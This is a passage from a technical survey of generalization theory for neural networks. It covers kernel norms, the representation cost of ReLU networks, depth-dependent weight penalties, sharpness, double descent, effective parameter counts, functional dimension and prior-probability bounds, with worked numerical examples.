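The kernel norm depends on the initial weights as well as on the function. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, derive the kernel for a network with one hidden linear unit, f(x) = a(w·x). If both layers have the same learning rate, it is

K(x, x′) = xᵀ(a²I + wwᵀ)x′.

Rescaling the layers changes this kernel but preserves the product aw, so the function stays the same. In the two-weight network with input 1, the kernel is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). For the same small change in output, the lazy formula therefore gives a squared distance about fifty times smaller from (10, 0.1) than from (1, 1).

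With two inputs, rescaling can reverse the ranking of two functions. Suppose the initial function is x₁ and we add either 2x₁ or 1.5x₂. If a = 1 and w = (1, 0), the squared kernel norms of these changes are 2 and 2.25, so the first change is simpler. If a = 10 and w = (0.1, 0), they are about 0.040 and 0.0225, so the second is simpler. The kernel norm is therefore a function-space measure only for fixed starting weights. Using different learning rates for the layers also changes the kernel.

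The balance between layers can also determine whether training is lazy. Kunin and colleagues trained a wide two-layer ReLU network to imitate a narrow one. At the same small overall scale, larger initial output weights led the hidden units to align with those of the narrow network, while larger initial first-layer weights led to no alignment. In linear networks, by contrast, rapid feature learning requires balanced layers.

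To track how much the kernel changes, Kunin and colleagues use the kernel distance

1 − ⟨K₀, K_t⟩/(‖K₀‖‖K_t‖),

where K₀ and K_t are the kernel matrices at the start and at time t, and ⟨K₀, K_t⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries. The distance is close to 0 in the lazy regime. But it ignores changes in the overall size of the kernel. In the example with α = 1, the kernel doubles while this distance stays at 0, and the lazy prediction is still wrong by almost half. A low kernel distance therefore does not guarantee that weight movement equals the kernel norm.

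### When the network learns features

Outside the lazy regime, φ(x) changes during training as the network adapts its internal features to the data. The calculation with the initial kernel then no longer applies, and training may favour functions that no fixed kernel would select.

Woodworth and colleagues show this with a model that computes β·x, where each coefficient β_i is the difference between the squares of two weights. All the weights start at α, so the initial output is zero. If α is very large, training finds the solution with the smallest Σβ_i², which corresponds to a kernel norm. If α is very small, it finds the solution with the smallest Σ|β_i|. For one training example with input (2, 1) and correct output 2, a very large α gives β = (0.8, 0.4) and a very small α gives β = (1, 0).

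No kernel norm can express the second preference. Every kernel norm comes from a dot product, so it satisfies ‖u + v‖² + ‖u − v‖² = 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖². The sum of absolute values does not satisfy this equation, since u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) give 8 on the left and 4 on the right. The total change of slope is also related to the size of the weights, but no kernel norm can express it either.

The difference strongly affects how much data the model needs. If only k of d coefficients are nonzero, a model with a very small starting scale can learn from a number of examples proportional to k log d, while the kernel solution needs a number proportional to d. Between the two extremes, training minimizes a quantity that changes gradually from one norm to the other.

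A moderately large α is enough to approximate the kernel solution, but α may have to be exponentially small to approximate the solution in the other limit. Real training may therefore fall between the two limits. A network can also start in the lazy regime and leave it later, which is one proposed explanation for why some networks generalize only long after they have fitted their training data.

### Distance and the amount of training data

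A measure that explains generalization should also reflect the benefit of more training data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST with five-layer networks of width 1,024. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and updated the weights after every example. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The table shows how each quantity changed with the number of training examples n.

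| Quantity | Rate | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialization | at least n^0.4 | at least 2.5 times as large |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | n | 10 times as large |
| Generalization bounds | at least n^0.68 | at least 4.8 times as large |
| Test error | n^−0.43 | 0.37 times as large |

The generalization bounds, including the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues, combine distance from initialization with the product of the layers' spectral norms. They indicate worse generalization as the networks improve.

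Some growth in distance is expected. In a linearized network, the shortest weight change that fits 1,001 examples also fits the first 1,000, so adding examples can never reduce the minimum distance. Fast growth is a problem because Arora and colleagues' bound is proportional to the distance divided by √n. If the distance grows like n^0.4, this ratio falls only like n^−0.1, much more slowly than the test error. For their simple target functions, the distance stays bounded and the ratio falls like n^−0.5.

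Nagarajan and Kolter considered whether another reference point would help. They trained networks from the same initial weights on two independent datasets and measured the distance between the results. This distance grew much as the distance from initialization did, so the networks were not all moving towards a common distant point that could serve as the reference instead. The distance from initialization also grew when the networks were trained with squared error, so the endless growth of weights under cross-entropy cannot be the only cause. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

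They trace the problem to uniform convergence, the method used to derive these bounds. This method bounds the generalization gap for every function in a set at once. In several examples, including a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, they prove that the resulting bound is at least about 1 − ε, which is nearly useless, even if the set contains only classifiers that training produces and whose test error is at most ε. They attribute this to learned boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities that hardly affect test error.

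In these examples, replacing distance with a function-space measure would not fix the bound, because the set excludes every function with a high test error. The result does not cover training with explicit regularization such as weight decay. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) later estimated generalization directly from unlabelled data, without a complexity measure of this kind.

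## The smallest weights that compute a given curve

The kernel norm measures a function by how far the weights move to compute it, but only for fixed starting weights and only while training stays nearly linear. Representation cost, the smallest weight norm with which a network can compute a given function, needs neither condition. Rescaling a layer or adding units that cancel each other out can raise a particular network's weight norm without changing this minimum.

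The minimum matters in practice because weight decay adds λ times the norm to the loss. The loss depends only on the function, so among weights that compute the same function, those with the smallest norm give the lowest total. A network that minimizes this total therefore computes the function with the lowest sum of the loss and λ times the representation cost.

### One input and one hidden layer

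Savarese and colleagues calculate how small the weights can be in a network that computes a given curve. The network has the form f(x) = Σ a_k ReLU(w_k x + b_k) + c, with any number of hidden units. They measure the size of the weights by half their squared norm, ½Σ(a_k² + w_k²), which excludes the biases.

Rescaling a hidden unit changes a and w but preserves |a||w|. Since ½(a² + w²) − |a||w| = ½(|a| − |w|)², the smallest value of ½(a² + w²) under rescaling is |a||w|, reached when the unit is balanced, meaning |a| = |w|. The product |a||w| is also the amount by which the unit changes the slope of f at the point where it switches on or off. The hidden units together must produce every change of slope in f, so the sum of ½(a² + w²) over them is at least the total change of slope, ∫ |f″(x)| dx.

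There is also a boundary term. A unit can face right, like ReLU(x − t), or left, like ReLU(t − x). Both bend upwards by the same amount at t, but the first has slopes 0 and 1 on its two sides and the second has slopes −1 and 0. Adding the slopes at the far left and far right gives 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second, so for a whole network the absolute value of this sum is at most Σ|a_k||w_k|. Savarese and colleagues prove that the larger of the two lower bounds is the exact cost:

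cost(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

| Function | Total change of slope | Sum of the end slopes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute value of x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One tent | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Two separate tents | 8 | 0 | 8 |

A straight line needs as large a weight norm as the absolute value because the network has to build it from two units, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The formula also covers smooth curves, which no finite ReLU network computes exactly. Closer approximations need more units, but the weight norm can stay bounded.

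The tent in the table is ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and is zero elsewhere. Its slope changes by 1, −2 and 1. Each unit adds ½(w² + a²) to the network's total. In the network with the smallest total, the two outer units add 1 each, and the middle unit, with w = √2 and a = −√2, adds 2. Rescaling the middle unit to w = 10 and a = −0.2, with its bias scaled to match, leaves the function unchanged but raises that unit's contribution to ½(100 + 0.04) = 50.02 and the total to 52.02. Judged by its actual weights, this one tent looks more complex than two separate tents computed by a balanced network with a total of 8. The representation cost, which is the smallest total that can produce a given function, ranks them correctly, at 4 for one tent and 8 for two.

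Different functions can also have the same cost, because the cost doesn't depend on whether the slope changes gradually or all at once. For example, joining the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) with straight lines gives ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), which has cost 2. The single unit 2ReLU(x − 1.5) fits the same points and also has cost 2, although the two functions differ by 0.5 at x = 1.5. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the data points with straight lines, with suitable slopes beyond the outermost points, always gives a fit with the minimum cost.

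### More than one input

With several inputs, a unit bends the function along a line, plane or hyperplane. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) extend the theory to this case in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*. They add a linear term whose weights are not penalized, which removes the boundary term. If no two units bend along the same hyperplane, the smallest penalty for a finite network's function is then Σ|a_k|‖w_k‖, as before.

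For general functions they use the Radon transform, the operation behind medical CT scans. It records the integral of f over every hyperplane, identified by a direction u and a distance t from the origin. For sufficiently smooth functions of an odd number d of inputs, the cost is

‖f‖_R = γ_d ∫∫ |∂_t^(d+1) Rf(u, t)| dt du,

where Rf is the Radon transform and γ_d is a constant. With one input, the hyperplanes are points and the formula reduces to the total change of slope. With more inputs it needs more derivatives, so a function must be smoother to have a finite cost. Squeezing a bump into a tenth of its width makes it ten times as expensive in any dimension, which discourages a network from fitting data with narrow spikes.

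Without the unpenalized linear term, Ongie and colleagues can only bound the minimum weight size. The lower bound is the larger of ‖f‖_R and twice the length of the average gradient far from the origin, and the upper bound is their sum. The function |x₁| + x₂ reaches its upper bound of 4. With a single input, |x| + x equals 2ReLU(x) and its minimum weight size is 2, because one unit can produce both the bend and the linear part.

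The two-input counterpart of the tent is the pyramid ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|). A network with one hidden layer, however wide, needs an infinite weight norm to compute it, because the pyramid's creases stop at its edges and each hidden unit's crease is an infinite line. With a second hidden layer, the norm is finite, since the first layer can compute |x₁| and |x₂| and a single unit in the second can combine them into the pyramid. So whether a function counts as simple can depend on the architecture.

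The infinite-width theory also applies to networks of ordinary size. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, look for a function that minimizes a data-fitting term plus this cost, among all functions with finite cost. They prove that one solution is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, fewer hidden units than data points, and an added linear term. They also show that a small cost limits the generalization gap in binary classification.

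### Depth and the choice of penalty

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, studies how the smallest squared weight norm that computes a given function changes as networks get deeper. The change is clearest in linear networks. Let s_k be the singular values of a linear map, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. The smallest squared norm with which L weight matrices can compute the map is L·Σ s_k^(2/L). Suppose one map stretches one direction ninefold and erases the other, while a second map leaves both directions unchanged. At L = 2, the minimum squared norm per layer is 9 for the first map and 2 for the second. At L = 20, it is about 1.25 for the first and still 2 for the second. As depth grows, this minimum depends less on how much the map stretches each direction and approaches the number of directions it does not erase, which is the rank of the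 map.

For ReLU networks, Jacot proves that the smallest sum of squared weights needed to compute a function, divided by the number of layers, approaches a limit between two kinds of rank as depth grows. The lower bound is the Jacobian rank, the largest number of independent directions in which the output can change near any one input. The upper bound is the bottleneck rank, the smallest number k such that the function can be split into two steps with only k numbers passed between them. To prove the upper bound, Jacot constructs a network that compresses the input to k numbers, copies them through many layers and then expands them. Each copying layer adds k to the sum, and in a very deep network these layers account for most of the total.

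This preference can produce a fit whose rank is too low. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite dataset by projecting the inputs onto a line and joining up the outputs along it. In a very deep network, the fit with the smallest weights is therefore close to rank 1 even when the true function has a higher rank. Jacot argues that the fit with the smallest weights has the right rank over a range of intermediate depths, and that this range grows with the amount of data.

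With one input and one output, every function that is not constant has rank 1, so one tent and a hundred tents have the same limiting penalty per layer. Nakhleh and Nowak get a very different result with another penalty. They require the absolute weights entering each unit beyond the first hidden layer to sum to at most 1, draw the first-layer weights from a fixed bounded set, and penalize the absolute weights of the output layer. For ReLU networks with one input, adding any number of layers then lowers the smallest penalty for a function by at most a fixed factor.

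The disagreement comes from how each penalty changes when a function is scaled. With the sum of squares, a deep network can spread a large multiplication over its layers, so doubling the output of a 20-layer linear network raises the penalty by only about 7%. Nakhleh and Nowak's measure is a norm, so doubling a function doubles its penalty. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that some of the well-known advantages of depth in representing rapidly oscillating functions come from repeated rescaling across layers and disappear under their measure.

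Even a small change to the penalty matters. If the biases in the one-input network count towards the norm, a bend of size s at position t adds s√(1 + t²) to the penalty, and the tent's total is about 6.1 instead of 4. Moving the tent 100 units to the right raises the total to about 404, although its shape is the same. When the biases are not counted, the total stays at 4 wherever the tent is.

### When training reaches the smallest weights

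With weight decay, every unit is balanced at any stationary point of training. Rescaling a unit by α does not change the unpenalized loss, so at a stationary point it cannot change the penalty to first order either. The derivative of ½(α²w² + a²/α²) at α = 1 is w² − a², which must therefore be zero. Balanced units can still partly cancel one another, so the measured norm can exceed the representation cost. At a global minimum of the penalized loss, no weight is wasted this way and the two are equal.

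Savarese and colleagues reached this minimum in practice when they fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, using a weight penalty of 10⁻⁵. The minimum was 4.35, and the weights of both networks attained it, although the networks computed slightly different curves. The problem was very small, so this result does not establish that large networks get equally close.

Without weight decay, infinitely small gradient steps preserve w² + b² − a² for each unit, again because rescaling leaves the loss unchanged. A network that starts out unbalanced keeps the same imbalance. If all the weights start near zero, training ends with a² ≈ w² + b², which minimizes the sum of squares only when the biases are included. When they are left out, (w² + a²)/2 is 2.12 for the tent's middle unit instead of the minimum of 2, and about 50 instead of 1 for a bend of size 1 at x = 100.

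Under cross-entropy the weights grow without limit, so any fixed initial imbalance becomes negligible in comparison. Jacot notes that representation cost also describes the bias of this kind of training. However, Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions, and that point may not have the smallest norm.

### Sharpness and roughness with one input

Sharpness can also limit the change of slope, through the same inequality used to balance the units. If a one-input network fits its training data exactly, the Hessian of its squared-error loss, (1/2n)Σ(f(x_i) − y_i)², is the average over the training examples of the outer product of the output's parameter gradient with itself. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is therefore at least the squared length of the average gradient.

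For a unit with weights a and w that bends at t, three averages over the training inputs matter. Let p be the share of inputs on which the unit is active, q the average of x, and m the average distance from the bend, where inactive inputs count as zero in both q and m. The unit contributes w²m² + a²(p² + q²) to the squared length, which is at least 2|a||w|m√(p² + q²). Let g(t) be the smaller value of m√(p² + q²) for right-facing and left-facing units. Summing over the units gives

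λ_max ≥ 2 ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx.

Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where λ_max is at most 2/η. At those points, the weighted change of slope ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx is at most 1/η, so larger steps force the function to be smoother. This bound holds however unevenly the weights are split between the layers. A smooth function can still have an arbitrarily large λ_max, because rescaling the weights can increase λ_max without changing the function.

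The weight g makes the guarantee much weaker near the edge of the data. If the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at 0.9. A bend at 0.9 therefore counts about 800 times less than one at the centre, and bends beyond the outermost training inputs do not count.

Miyagawa bounds a different property, the average squared slope of the function at the training inputs, and the bound holds for any number of inputs. The first layer depends on x only through the product W₁x, so changing W₁ slightly has much the same effect as changing x. If the output is insensitive to small changes in W₁, it must be fairly insensitive to small changes in x. The bound also depends on the size of W₁, and it does not directly limit how the slope changes between the training inputs.

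### Flat networks that memorize

When the input has many dimensions, a network can avoid the penalty on bends almost entirely. Suppose there are n training inputs of length 1, pointing in random directions in a very high-dimensional space, with arbitrary labels of 1 and −1. Any two are nearly perpendicular, so each example can have its own hidden unit that is active on that example and no other. The network then fits every label and outputs zero for almost any new input. In one dimension, not every example can have its own unit, because a unit that bends in the middle of the data is active on every example to one side.

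If a unit takes the value s on its example, the squared gradient there, including the hidden bias, is s² + 2a². Fitting the label requires |a|s = 1, and the best rescaling reduces the squared gradient to 2√2. Since the examples share no units, their gradients are perpendicular and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2√2/n. With 1,000 examples, this minimum is stable for step sizes up to about 700. The representation cost does reflect the memorization. It is 2n, or 2,000 here, if each unit switches on halfway between the origin and its example.

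The memorizing network even has the lowest possible Hessian trace. On each example, the active units of any network contribute at least 2√2 times the sum of their |a| values to the trace, and that sum must be at least 1 for the network to fit the label. Training for the flattest solution would therefore not favor a network that had learned a pattern over the memorizing one.

In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) nevertheless argue for a link between flatness and generalization. They analyze two-layer networks without biases, using d examples whose inputs are drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The labels follow a multi-index model, meaning they depend on the input only through a few directions.

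Vardhan and colleagues first find the flattest rescaled version of each network that fits the data. When the hidden weights are independent of the training inputs, each ReLU unit is active on about half of those inputs, and the Hessian trace of this flattest version is roughly √d·Σ|a_k|‖w_k‖. The sum is the network's weight size once its units are balanced, so for such networks flatness and weight size favour the same solutions. The paper also describes a class of networks that generalize badly because their hidden units point away from the relevant directions, and states that rescaling cannot bring their trace below about √n times the minimum. It concludes that every network whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalizes when the labels are a sum of functions that each depend on one direction, and both the label noise and the approximation error are low. According to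 the paper, earlier flatness-based bounds, including those of Qiao and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues, either do not apply to this setting or are too loose.

The memorizing network casts doubt on these conclusions because it does not need biases. When there are as many random inputs as dimensions, they are almost surely linearly independent, so one can choose hidden weights that make a unit active on one training example and inactive on all the others. By the same calculation as before, a network with one such unit per example can reach the lowest trace of any network that fits the data. Each unit still responds to about half of all new inputs, and one can choose the weights so that the network's outputs on those inputs are far from correct. The link between flatness and generalization therefore seems to require hidden weights that are not tailored to individual examples.

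Vardhan and colleagues also claim that their results extend to networks with biases, but the same problem arises there. Wen and colleagues give a counterexample that uses biases. Vardhan and colleagues set it aside because it requires every training input to be a corner of the inputs' convex hull, which they say is rare for random inputs. But d random points in d dimensions almost surely form a simplex, the generalization of a triangle, so every point is a corner.

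## Wider networks with more parameters and smoother functions

A network with a separate hidden unit for each training example is too large by the standards of classical statistics. The oldest measure of the risk of overfitting is the parameter count. A model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data, and one with too many also fits the noise, so test error should follow a U-shaped curve as the count grows. The count is easy to obtain and doesn't change during training. However, unlike measures of compressed size, it treats a weight that needs two bits the same as one that needs thirty-two. A more serious problem is that the largest networks often compute the smoothest functions.

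### Test error after interpolation

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, tested the U-shaped prediction on ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They used 50,000 MNIST digits or 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, all reduced to 100 pixels, and trained without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. On MNIST, 32 hidden units (3,520 weights) were enough to classify every training example correctly. Test error kept falling as they added more units, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the examples.

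Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks did better only because they could represent the true labels better. They trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced all the labels with its predictions. A network of that size could then represent the labels perfectly, but test error still fell as size increased. It also fell after they randomized 5% of the new labels, although the larger networks fitted this noise exactly.

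They concluded that something other than size must limit these networks and suggested that training favours solutions with a small norm. The experiments support the first claim more strongly than the second, which is based on an analogy with matrix factorization.

### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) report a pattern they call double descent. As the parameter count grows, test error first follows the classical curve, falling and then rising to a peak where the model can just fit the training data. Beyond the peak it falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

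Belkin and colleagues' clearest example uses random Fourier features, which amount to a two-layer network whose first layer computes fixed random waves. Training adjusts only the output coefficients. With 10,000 MNIST images, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and they chose the one with the smallest norm. Both this norm and the test error fell as they added features.

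Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a one-hidden-layer network on 4,000 MNIST images. The peak was near 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and class, or about 50 hidden units. By the same rule, the peak for ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, would be at about a billion parameters. Many ImageNet models of the time were smaller, so Belkin and colleagues considered the classical curve more appropriate for them.

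### How an extra feature can smooth the fit

A network with two fixed ReLU features, which bend at 0.8 and 0.9, has just enough coefficients to fit the points (1, 1) and (2, 2). The only exact fit is 9ReLU(x − 0.8) − 8ReLU(x − 0.9), which rises steeply between the bends and then follows the line y = x.

With ReLU(x) added as a third feature, the old solution still works if the new feature's coefficient is 0, but there are now infinitely many other solutions. The solution with the smallest norm is approximately 0.993ReLU(x) + 0.062ReLU(x − 0.8) − 0.055ReLU(x − 0.9). Gradient descent from zero coefficients finds this solution for the same reason that it finds the shortest weight change in a linearized network.

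| Features | Squared coefficient norm | Steepest slope | Total change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

The model with more parameters computes a function whose total change of slope is about fifteen times smaller. The example depends on a conveniently placed third feature, but a large random collection of features is likely to contain some useful ones. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 and 4,000 random ReLU features, and the curve with 4,000 looked much smoother. The coefficient norm, scaled by the square root of the number of features, fell from about 695 to about 159. Without this scaling, duplicating every feature and halving the coefficients would divide the norm by √2 without changing the function.

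Extra features cannot increase the smallest norm of the coefficients that fit the data, but they can make the function less smooth. To fit the single point (1, 1), ReLU(x) alone needs a coefficient of 1, and the total change of slope is 1. If ReLU(x − 0.5) is also available, the smallest-norm coefficients are 0.8 and 0.4. The squared norm falls to 0.8, while the total change of slope rises to 1.2. Whether more parameters help therefore depends on how well the norm that training keeps small matches the regularity of the true function.

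### Input sensitivity across network sizes

Novak and colleagues examined this relation on a much larger scale by training 335,671 fully connected networks, with widths from 1 to 65,536, depths from 2 to 65, five nonlinearities and five optimizers. Among the 2,160 that fitted CIFAR-10 exactly, the one that did best on test images had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. However, very wide networks were rare in the sample, and all those of width 65,536 had depth 2.

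They measured input sensitivity with the Jacobian norm and also counted how often hidden units switch on or off as the input changes. At each switch, the input enters a region where the network computes a different linear function. They counted these switches along a closed path through 28 horizontally shifted copies of each test image.

The Jacobian norm correlated with the generalization gap on all four image datasets, even across networks of very different sizes. The number of transitions did not, because it depends strongly on the number of units. Although the number of transitions describes how the network responds to its input, it is not a function-space measure. Replacing each hidden unit with two copies and halving their outgoing weights doubles the number of transitions without changing any output or the Jacobian norm.

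Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. Correct labels, data augmentation, ReLUs instead of a saturating nonlinearity, and small batches instead of the full dataset were all associated with better generalization and a lower Jacobian norm. The number of transitions was also lower, except in the comparison of batch sizes.

Part of the correlation may come from confidence rather than smoothness. If p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, p changes with the input at a rate roughly proportional to p(1 − p). That product is largest at p = ½ and close to zero when the network is nearly certain, whether right or wrong. Some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

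The correlation also does not explain why large networks end up less sensitive. Novak and colleagues conjecture that large networks have a larger number of insensitive solutions, while small ones need more extreme weights to fit the data. This happens in the example with two and three features, but they did not test whether it happens in their networks.

### Effective parameters

Another response to double descent is that the number of parameters is the wrong quantity to plot on the horizontal axis. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In each experiment, the second descent began exactly where Belkin and colleagues switched to a different way of adding parameters. For trees, they first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged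 more and more full-grown trees. Averaging more trees lowered test error, which did not rise again. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier.

The change is less visible in linear regression. With n training examples and more than n features, the smallest-norm solution gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features. These combinations depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. Adding features improves the combinations, but the number of coefficients fitted to the labels stays at n. Curth and colleagues produced several peaks where they chose by alternating between fitting more combinations and adding features that only improved the existing ones.

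To put these methods on one scale, they used the fact that each predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, f(x) = Σ s_i(x) y_i. For m inputs x_j, the effective number of parameters is

p = (n/m) Σ_j Σ_i s_i(x_j)².

A method that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so its effective number of parameters is p = n/k, where n is the number of training examples. With 100 training examples, copying the nearest label uses 100 effective parameters and averaging the ten nearest uses 10. For ordinary linear regression with fewer features than examples, p equals the number of features on the training inputs.

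Once a model interpolates, p depends on the inputs used to compute it. A regression that fits every training label exactly has p = n on the training inputs, however many features it has. On test inputs, p fell as Curth and colleagues added features beyond n. When they plotted test error against p on test inputs, the double descent curve became a U shape in all three kinds of model. They left open whether the same holds for deep networks.

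The effective number of parameters depends on the fitting procedure and the inputs, not on the fitted function. If all 100 training labels are 1, copying the nearest label and averaging all 100 labels both produce the constant function 1, but the first method has 100 effective parameters and the second has 1.

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, apply a related measure, generalized degrees of freedom, to small neural networks. This measure adds up how much each fitted value changes when its own label changes. Since the labels are binary, they flip a few at a time, retrain the network, and estimate the effect by regressing the fitted values on the labels. The table shows results for networks with one hidden layer, trained on 200 examples whose labels were unrelated to the inputs.

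| Binary inputs | Hidden units | Weight decay | Parameters | Generalized degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 9 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 41 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.01 | 101 | 124.21 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.1 | 101 | 59.32 |

Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so the function consists of four numbers and extra hidden units add almost no degrees of freedom. With eight inputs, stronger weight decay halves the degrees of freedom of the same architecture. The value of 124.21 exceeds the number of parameters, which cannot happen in ordinary linear regression. This is probably because changing one label can lead training to a quite different solution. The measure also requires a lot of computation, since each estimate in the table took about 1,000 retrainings per dataset.

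### Functional dimension

One can also correct the parameter count for redundancy in the weights without using the labels. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) define the functional dimension at a weight setting as the number of independent ways the function can change when the weights change slightly. On a finite set of inputs, this number is the rank of the neural tangent kernel matrix. It cannot exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs, so a network with one output has a functional dimension of at most 1,000 on 1,000 training examples, however many weights it has.

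The first example has one input, two hidden units, a ReLU at the output and seven parameters. At some weights, the function is flat and then bends twice. Its two bend points, two slopes and starting height can all vary, so the functional dimension is 5. The other two directions only rescale the hidden units. At other weights, the function is zero up to a single bend and then rises at a constant slope, and the functional dimension is 2.

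Despite its name, functional dimension is a property of the weights, and Grigsby and colleagues show that it can differ between weights that compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units and an output bias but no output ReLU can compute ReLU(x) with one unit, while the other bends at x = 1 and has an outgoing weight of 0. Small changes to the weights can then move the function in four directions, by changing its slope, moving its bend, shifting its overall height or adding a second bend at x = 1. If the network instead computes ReLU(x) with two identical units, each with half the outgoing weight, only the first three directions remain.

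*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) takes the largest functional dimension over all weight settings, which depends only on the architecture. The paper proves that for every deep ReLU architecture of width at least two, this maximum equals the expected value, which is the parameter count minus one for each hidden unit, because a unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the function. For an MNIST network with 1,000 hidden units, this reduces the count only slightly, from 795,010 to 794,010.

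In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng and Shen (2026) similarly use rescaling and permutation to tighten estimates of how many distinct functions an architecture can compute at a given precision. They prove that every sufficiently smooth, function-preserving transformation of the weights is a combination of these two operations. Particular weight settings can be redundant in further ways, as with the two identical units. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner (2026) describes the generic sets of weights that compute the same function in one family of three-layer networks, and gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two weight settings are equivalent.

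A count that also takes the target function into account can be much lower. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane in weight space is certain to contain a solution. If the target is itself a network with R hidden units and D inputs, where D is at least 5, the trained network has M hidden units, and data is unlimited, the intrinsic dimension lies between R(D − 2) + M and R(D + 1) + M. For 100 inputs, 5 target units and 1,000 trained units, this is between 1,490 and 1,505, compared with 102,000 parameters. Each additional hidden unit in the trained network adds 102 parameters but raises both bounds by only 1. Intrinsic dimension is a property of the learning problem, so it cannot rank two trained networks that solve the same problem.

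## Flatness and path norm against the probability of a function

Unlike intrinsic dimension, the prior probability P(f) can differ between networks that solve the same problem. P(f) is the chance that a network with randomly initialized weights computes the function f, so it covers every region of weight space that produces f, whereas sharpness is measured around a single point.

### From probability to test error

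Zhang and colleagues connect P(f) to test error through a bound that David McAllester published in 1998. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every function f that fits all of them has an error on new data of at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof is short. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If ε exceeds the bound, this probability is less than δ·P(f). The probabilities P(f) sum to 1, so the chance that any function fits the data while its error exceeds its bound is at most δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a function with P(f) = e^(−1,000) has an error of at most about 10%, and one with P(f) = e^(−3,000) at most about 30%.

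The bound holds for any P fixed before seeing the training data, so it is useful only if the functions that fit real data are fairly probable under P. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that they are, because random weights favour simple functions and real tasks have a lot of structure. They rely on a result from algorithmic information theory, P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b), where K̃(f) is a computable estimate of the function's description length, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. This makes complex functions improbable, but a simple function may be improbable too. The result describes the form of the bias but does not prove that neural networks have it, so Valle Pérez and colleagues checked by sampling.

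The marginal likelihood P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit the training set S. By Bayes' rule, if one draws random weights and keeps only those that fit S, the function f turns up with probability P(f)/P(S). A second bound covers the average error ε of functions drawn this way:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

P(S) is at least as large as the P(f) of any one function that fits, so this bound is often the tighter of the two. It describes trained networks only if training also finds functions roughly in proportion to P(f). Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) by training between 10,000 and a million networks from different random weights. They usually stopped each run as soon as the network fitted the training set, and they counted how often each labelling of the test inputs appeared. According to Zhang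 and colleagues, the frequencies matched P(f)/P(S) to first order for several architectures, datasets and optimizers. A million runs cannot measure a probability far below one in a million, so direct counting covers only the functions that training finds most often.

### Estimating the probability

One can calculate P(f) exactly for a very simple model, such as a classifier with one weight w and one bias b that labels an input x by the sign of wx + b. Its outputs for the inputs −1 and 1 are b − w and b + w, which have the same sign exactly when |b| > |w|. Suppose the initialization draws w and b independently from normal distributions centred on zero, with the standard deviation of b twice that of w. The two labels then agree with probability (2/π)·arctan 2, or about 0.70. P(f) is therefore about 0.35 for each of the two constant labellings and about 0.15 for each of the two that separate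 the inputs.

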